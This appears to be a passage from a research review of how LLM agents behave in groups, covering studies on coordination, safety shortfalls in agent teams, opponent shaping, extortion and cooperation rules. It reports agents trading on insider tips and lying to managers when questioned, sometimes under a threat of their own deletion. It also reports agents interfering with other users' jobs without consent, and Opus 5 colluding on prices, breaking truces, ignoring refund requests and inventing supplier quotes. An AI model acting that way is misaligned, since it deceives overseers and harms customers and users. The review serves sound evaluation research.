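*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes a comparison of the last kind. Each group had nine agents, and each agent could send a request to resource A or resource B, or wait. A group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. The researchers added a random number to each prompt. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Pooled across all 24 groups, the prompts were identical in the two conditions.

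Agents chose A about equally often either way (158 and 160 of 216 choices). But when the members of a group saw different numbers, their choices varied enough for nine of the 24 groups to complete every job. This effect exists only in groups, and a test of individual replies could not have predicted it because the replies had hardly changed overall.

### Insider trading by one agent and by three

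In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) in a simulated investment firm. Public analysis recommends holding a company's shares, but a colleague gives the agent a confidential tip about a merger. The agent can trade on the tip, and must then report the basis of its decision to a manager. If it trades and hides the tip, the manager asks directly whether it knew about the merger.

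In the team version, one agent gathers information, a second recommends a strategy, and a third decides and writes the report. Onyame and colleagues used four instruction styles, from an ethical prompt that forbids insider trading to a ruthless one that encourages lying and breaking the law. They combined these with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model.

Persistent deception means the agents traded on the tip, hid it in the report and kept hiding it when questioned. It rose from 7% of runs for single agents to 37% for teams under the ethical prompt, and from 60% to 83% under the ruthless one. Nearly half of the rise under the ethical prompt came from one condition, in which missing a performance target could lead to layoffs, closure and the agent's own deletion. The table shows that condition and the highest rate that three independent chances to deceive could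 produce.

| Instructions | Single agent | Team of three | Maximum from three independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 9% | 80% | 25% |
| Neutral | 28% | 87% | 63% |
| Profit-maximising | 40% | 92% | 78% |
| Ruthless | 68% | 87% | 97% |

Extra chances could therefore explain the rise under the ruthless prompt, but not the much larger rise under the ethical prompt, where working in a team must have changed what the agents did.

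Teams differed from single agents mostly in how often they decided to trade. Pooled over all conditions, 35% of single agents and 68% of teams traded on the tip. Of those that traded, 91% of single agents and 91% of teams hid the tip in their reports. Some teams privately agreed on a cover story, which a single agent can't do, but this barely affected how often they lied after trading.

The result doesn't establish that live interaction caused the extra trades. The information agent's role is to pass on both public and private signals, including the tip. The deciding agent then receives the tip through the other agents, along with a recommendation. Giving a single agent a recording of those messages would show whether it trades just as often. Onyame and colleagues don't report running this test or matching compute across conditions. The models they tested are also well behind current ones.

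A remedy called PACT uses a small model, trained on general examples of honesty, to guide the training of a larger model by scoring the text the larger model writes. With PACT, persistent deception fell from 31% to 6% for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. Teams still deceived more than twice as often as single agents, so testing only single agents after the training would have understated the deception that remained.

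### Work that belongs to nobody

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, followed up Shen and colleagues' work by investigating why teams score worse on safety. In one task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal here if missed. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 test patients. Because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, the program can't meet both goals, and the agents have to choose which one to sacrifice.

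Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders that couldn't message one another. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, and the table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Team's shortfall against a single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points |
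| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point |

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest shortfall, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how the model behaves when tested alone, or even from how a team of the same model did on another task.

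Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Coders were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they found this, they were also less likely to fix it. The single agents' programs caught 24 points more cases on average, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

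That adjustment is suggestive but not conclusive. Another model labelled the transcripts knowing how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in the recommender task.

The experiments with different team structures provide stronger evidence. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and letting it change any file raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, to about the single-agent level. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own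 modules.

Longer context can't easily explain this gap, because the single agent had the whole job in one context while each coder worked on one part. But the behaviour may not require other agents. A single agent assigned one module, with ordinary software supplying the rest, might also leave the complete program untested. If it did, the cause would be the narrow assignment, and a single-agent test could detect the behaviour.

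### One agent for each user

The teams in those tasks shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user and compete for a shared resource. They compared teams of these agents with one coordinator agent that served every user, across 77 scenarios. The table shows results for two models when the team's agents could communicate.

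| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline: value merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

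In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Lack of compute is an unlikely cause, since Opus 5 teams that could communicate used about 3.4 billion of the about 5.4 billion tokens that all the arrangements used in one pass through 74 of the scenarios. But the coordinator saw every user's request, while each team agent started with only its own user's, so the comparison does not separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of dividing the information.

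The causes differed between environments. In the computing-budget environment, agents left more of the work to others as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size, which is consistent with diffusion of responsibility.

Among the personal assistants, the problem was often timing. The user's request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of episodes, but it was in that agent's context when the order was placed in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time. Rerunning the failures without the rule produced 46%, so the rule explains only part of the 73%. Late messages can occur only when there is a second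 party, though that party could be scripted.

At the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message one another succeeded more often than teams whose agents could (81% against 70%), so communication wasn't the main problem. The agents often had the facts but booked the patient for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Firmer booking instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But Paliskara and colleagues gave these instructions only to the teams, so the comparison doesn't show that teams would beat a coordinator given the same instructions.

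Group scores can also hide how agents treat one another. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario.

### Claude Opus 5 in an audit and in the Arena

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit of about 3,200 sessions in which another model probed Opus 5 in simulated situations. A judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, and Opus 5 had better overall alignment scores than Anthropic's other recent models. In Vending-Bench Arena that same month, Opus 5 joined price agreements in every game and broke 11 truces.

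These results are consistent because the audit and the Arena measured different things. The audit's score for deceiving users doesn't cover a broken truce, which deceives a rival agent. Audit scores are also averages over scenarios that mostly offer no chance to commit any particular offence, and Anthropic cautions that they are useful mainly for comparing models. A model can score better than its predecessors and still behave badly when its instructions reward only profit.

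The audit also covered few situations with several agents. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had review a draft of the assessment, recommended acknowledging this. It also noted early signs that Opus 5, when directing other agents, could pass their claims on to users without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to include settings with several agents in future.

The presence of other agents doesn't by itself explain the Arena results, since Opus 5 left other users' jobs alone when it shared a computing budget. The Arena added direct competition and a profit target. Some of Opus 5's misconduct there could have happened without a rival. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. It also invented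 competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers.

The single-player version of the game also has customers and suppliers, so Andon Labs could compare how often Opus 5 withholds refunds there and in the Arena. If the rates were equal, the audit would have missed a tendency that doesn't depend on other agents. If Opus 5 withheld refunds only in the Arena, competition would be the more likely cause. Researchers could test whether the length of the game matters by presenting the same refund request on the first day and after months of simulated trading.

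## Attempts to change the behaviour by training and by rules

Putting one coder in charge of safety changed how a software team behaved without changing the underlying model. Agents that work for different users rarely have a manager who could assign such a role, so researchers have tried training agents to deal with their opponents better and changing the rules so that even selfish agents gain by cooperating.

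### Shaping how an opponent learns

An agent that learns by trial and error, which researchers call a naive learner if it treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings, usually does treat the other player that way. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma typically end in mutual defection, because each adjusts to the other's current behaviour and ignores its own effect on the other's later behaviour.

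*Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on how the other player learns. For example, an agent might cooperate at a loss for a while so that its opponent learns to cooperate, and then benefit from that cooperation. A 2018 method called LOLA calculates how the opponent's next weight update will respond to the agent's choices. Agents trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat when they played each other, but the method needs to know the opponent's learning rule and accounts for only one update.

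Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, developed a method for language models, ShapeLLM, that needs no such knowledge. Both players are copies of Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and each move is a single letter. Training runs in trials of five episodes, each lasting 20 rounds:

1. In every round, the naive learner sees the payoffs and both players' last moves. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began.
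2. After each episode, the naive learner updates its weights to raise its own score per episode.
3. The shaper's weights stay the same, but its outcome counts carry over, so it can see how the learner's behaviour is changing.
4. After the fifth episode, the shaper updates its weights to raise its total score over the whole trial.

The shaper's reward therefore includes whatever it gains later in the trial from what the learner learned earlier. The table shows average points per round after training.

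| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies: one player wins if the coins match, the other if they differ | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken: going straight beats swerving, but both crash if neither swerves | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt: the stag pays most, but only if both hunt it | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
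| Prisoner's dilemma, with the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation doubled to 6 | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up almost always cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The learner could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting. If the shaper had needed to leave it 1 point per round, the shaper could have defected in at most two thirds of rounds and earned 3.67 points per round. The shaper's score above 3.67 came from a weakness in how the learner learned.

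One likely weakness is that an agent that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting would earn a higher reward. In a variant where both models started by cooperating 99% of the time, some runs moved away from cooperation only after the researchers added a bonus for trying both moves.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave a naive learner the outcome counts for the current episode, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players still earned 1 point. But this learner updated after every episode at the usual learning rate, while the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma updated a fifth as often with a tenth of the learning rate. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations showed that differences in learning speed alone can determine where a population ends up, so a slow naive learner would be a useful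 further control.

Learners lost heavily whether they initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shapers earned 3.95 to 3.99 points. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each learner, so they didn't test whether a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it hadn't trained against.

The same method also produced cooperation when it suited the shaper. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive learners settled on the safe option of hunting hare, but with a shaper every run settled on hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the method produced cooperation only after the researchers doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' scores, but this moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, since such a shaper loses nothing when its partner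 exploits it.

### Extortion between learning agents

Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can make cooperation its opponent's best response while keeping most of the gains, which is called extortion. In the game used by Weis and colleagues, a simple example, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim loses 1.

Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after its opponent cooperates, and never after its opponent defects. If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter averages 1.29 points and the opponent 0.43. However often the opponent cooperates, the extorter earns three times as much. The opponent could refuse this split by always defecting, but then both would earn nothing.

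Two players that both follow this rule would end in mutual defection, because each would have to earn three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn nothing. Yet Weis and colleagues argue that when agents keep learning, mutual extortion leads to cooperation. They tested the argument one step at a time, using a standard form of reinforcement learning and a second method in which the agent learns to predict the whole game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move.

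The first claim is that training against varied opponents teaches an agent to adapt within an episode. This is the best-supported claim because an agent trained only against randomly drawn strategies did adapt, though those strategies responded only to the previous round.

The second claim is that an agent that adapts is open to extortion. The researchers froze the first agent's weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to take the larger share, earning about 0.9 points per round with the prediction method and about 1.25 with the standard one. Steady mutual cooperation would earn each agent 1 point, so at 0.9 the new agent beat its victim but did worse than it would have by cooperating. The 1.25 figure may reflect a more complicated way of exploiting the victim, because the play that produced it was irregular.

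In the third step, the researchers let two trained extorters learn against each other. Each needed the other's cooperation and responded to the other's incentives, so both cooperated more, first within episodes and then through changes to their weights. The fixed extorters in the example could not do this because they never adapt. With the standard method, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later returned to mutual defection.

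Both methods reached cooperation when agents trained against a mix of learners and random strategies. Early in this training, the agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more as it went on. This fits the argument, as does the finding that agents switched to defection when the researchers told them whom they were playing. An agent that knows it faces another learner can defect and adapt only to the random strategies, so the other learner cannot extort it.

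Weis and colleagues tested only small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma, but they expect the result to carry over to large models, which also learn in context and train on varied material. A chat model that doesn't adjust its play to its partner, like the ones Teo tested, would resist extortion, but its partner also couldn't persuade it to cooperate.

### Adding an explicit opponent model

Another approach, which needs fewer resources than training, is to leave the model's weights unchanged and have it write down hypotheses about its opponent. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) builds on Hypothetical Mind, an earlier system of this kind. Against tit-for-tat, Hypothetical Mind defected for the immediate gain, its opponent defected in return, and the two got stuck in mutual defection. The paper's version, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds a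 review of past moves and a step for changing strategy.

The system prompts GPT-4o to propose several hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, each of which predicts the next move. A correct prediction moves a hypothesis's score 30% of the way towards 1, and a wrong one moves it 30% of the way towards −1. The agent relies on hypotheses that score at least 0.7. A hypothesis starting from 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach that threshold, which is a long time in a ten-round game. A single wrong prediction always drops a hypothesis below the threshold. Even a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.4, and two correct predictions are then needed to bring it back above 0.7.

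After each round, the system also calculates regret, the extra payoff the agent would have earned from its best reply to the opponent's actual move. It uses both the predictions and the regret to choose a strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, regret alone can't restore cooperation. With the payoffs used here (10, 6, 2 and 0), cooperating always produces regret (4 points against a cooperator and 2 against a defector), while defecting never does. Yet in the published example against tit-for-tat, the agent returned to cooperation, probably because of the language model's own reasoning about the longer run, since regret favours defection.

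The gain over plain GPT-4o depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system did best against tit-for-tat, always defect and a script that gives in once the agent retaliates, while plain GPT-4o did best against grim trigger and two language-model opponents with assigned personalities. The full system did better in rock-paper-scissors, where it scored highest overall, and in a game about dividing troops among three battlefields. In that game, its lead grew as the number of possible pairs of allocations rose from 100 to 784.

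Liu, Zhang and Wen ran each match only five times, mostly against opponents that followed fixed rules. Their proof that the system converges to a best response assumes that the opponent's strategy doesn't change and is among the hypotheses. Neither the tests nor the proof covers an opponent that is also modelling the agent.

*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate its opponent's hidden type, instead of prompting it to do so. In each turn, the model writes down an estimate and then chooses an action based on it. Training alternates between these two steps while the model plays against itself. The researchers reward an estimate according to how likely it makes the opponent's next move, so they don't need to tell the model the true type. If the model guesses that a seller is patient and the seller then lowers its price only slightly, the guess earns a high reward.

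The researchers used a bargaining game over the price of an item and a simple three-card poker game. Each player had a hidden personality, such as "urgent" in bargaining or "aggressive" in poker. To test whether the estimates mattered, they replaced the trained model's estimates with random or correct ones without changing the model. The scores below are against an ordinary prompted agent.

| Estimate used to choose actions | Bargaining, as buyer | Bargaining, as seller | Poker, moving second | Poker, moving first |
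|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Correct | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The model's own estimates captured over 70% of the possible gain in three of the four cases, but less than a quarter for the seller. Training the estimates also helped. A version that wrote estimates but was trained only on its choice of action scored 0.204 in bargaining and 0.031 in poker, compared with 0.321 and 0.091 for the full version. Xie and colleagues' training on recorded decisions had improved play but left forecasts poor, so training estimation and choice of action separately may be an improvement.

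The comparison with prompted agents overstates the method's advantage in poker, because those agents made illegal moves in 23% to 55% of games and lost 3 points each time. A fairer baseline is the same model trained directly on game rewards, which almost never broke the rules. In games without illegal moves, *EpiAgent* beat this baseline, scoring 0.092 versus 0.041 in bargaining and 0.042 versus −0.026 in poker.

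The gains held, without retraining, against several agents that chose their moves in different ways. But every opponent ran on the same base model and had a personality that was used in training and described in the prompt. The reward also relies on the model's ability to judge how its opponent would behave, which is easiest when the opponent is a copy of it. An opponent built on another company's model, without any of those personalities, would be a much harder test.

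### Changing the rules instead of the agent

Tewolde and colleagues compared four rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, without changing the models. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players get new partners each round but can see how those partners have behaved. A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following rules that everyone knows in advance. Under a contract, players pay each other depending on what they do.

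The researchers proved that each of these can support full cooperation as an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round. They then tested each one on six models in four social dilemmas. In the table below, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that scored above average became more common over 1,000 steps.

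| Rule | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, also showing the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did better than repetition largely because they remove the need to predict the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the other player does.

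In repeated games, cooperating benefits an agent only if its partner reciprocates, and the agent has to judge whether it will from at most three visible rounds. One agent also has to cooperate first, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the opening round in two of the four games.

Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning contract applied to everyone who accepted it, so a group needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other player did. Proposals for the trust game were much weaker, and most models got them right only 50% to 67% of the time.

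A simple mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does, so delegating is never worse than defecting. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still didn't delegate consistently, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts.

Reputation did worst, and agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. One difficulty is that punishing a defector looks like an ordinary defection in the punisher's own record. Showing the records of past partners lowered cooperation further, although it should solve this problem by revealing whom the agent was punishing. Showing fewer past rounds raised cooperation under reputation, as in the memory experiments, but made no difference under repetition, where the range was only two to four rounds.

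The selection results are encouraging, but they describe a population that has lost most of its weak partners, and an agent in an open market can't remove such partners. Total cooperation also doesn't measure fairness, because contracts transfer points. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 on this scale and GPT-4o scored 0.45.

The contracts also worked because the software collected every payment. None of the rules made the models more cooperative in general, since the same models defected almost every time in the unmodified games. If enforcement failed, there would be little reason to expect cooperation to last.

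### Better opponent models help both sides of a bargain

An accurate model of an opponent helps an agent cooperate only if cooperation is the best response to that opponent. If the opponent always cooperates, a more accurate model leads a selfish agent to defect sooner. Part of the gain from Reflective Hypothetical Mind came from exploiting an opponent that gives in.

In bargaining, *EpiAgent* raised the score of the side that used it and lowered the other side's. A score of 0 means a price at the player's limit, and 1 means its target price. When two ordinary prompted agents negotiated, the buyer averaged −0.052 and the seller 0.326. With *EpiAgent* as the buyer, the buyer's score rose to 0.160 and the seller's fell to 0.227. With *EpiAgent* as the seller, the seller's score rose to 0.429 and the buyer's fell to −0.136.

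Opponent modelling seems more likely to lead to cooperation when both sides can do it. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, only one player could shape the other, and the shaper took nearly everything unless its payoffs favoured cooperation. In Weis and colleagues' third step, both players could extort and adapt, and extortion mostly gave way to cooperation. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different networks and training methods. Training two ShapeLLM shapers against each other would test this more directly.

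Shaping through weight updates is a risk only for agents that train on their own interactions, and most deployed models keep their weights fixed while they play. Extortion within an episode is the more immediate concern because it needs only an opponent that adapts in context. Researchers could test current models against a script that cooperates five times in seven after the model cooperates and never after it defects. They could then compare how often the model cooperates with this script and with a generous partner, and check whether it ever refuses an unequal split to get a better one.

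Rules can likewise support both helpful and harmful cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can cooperate at other people's expense, for example by colluding. In the vending-machine example, a contract that fined a seller more than its first-day gain from undercutting would have kept the cartel together, and customers would have gone on paying the higher price.
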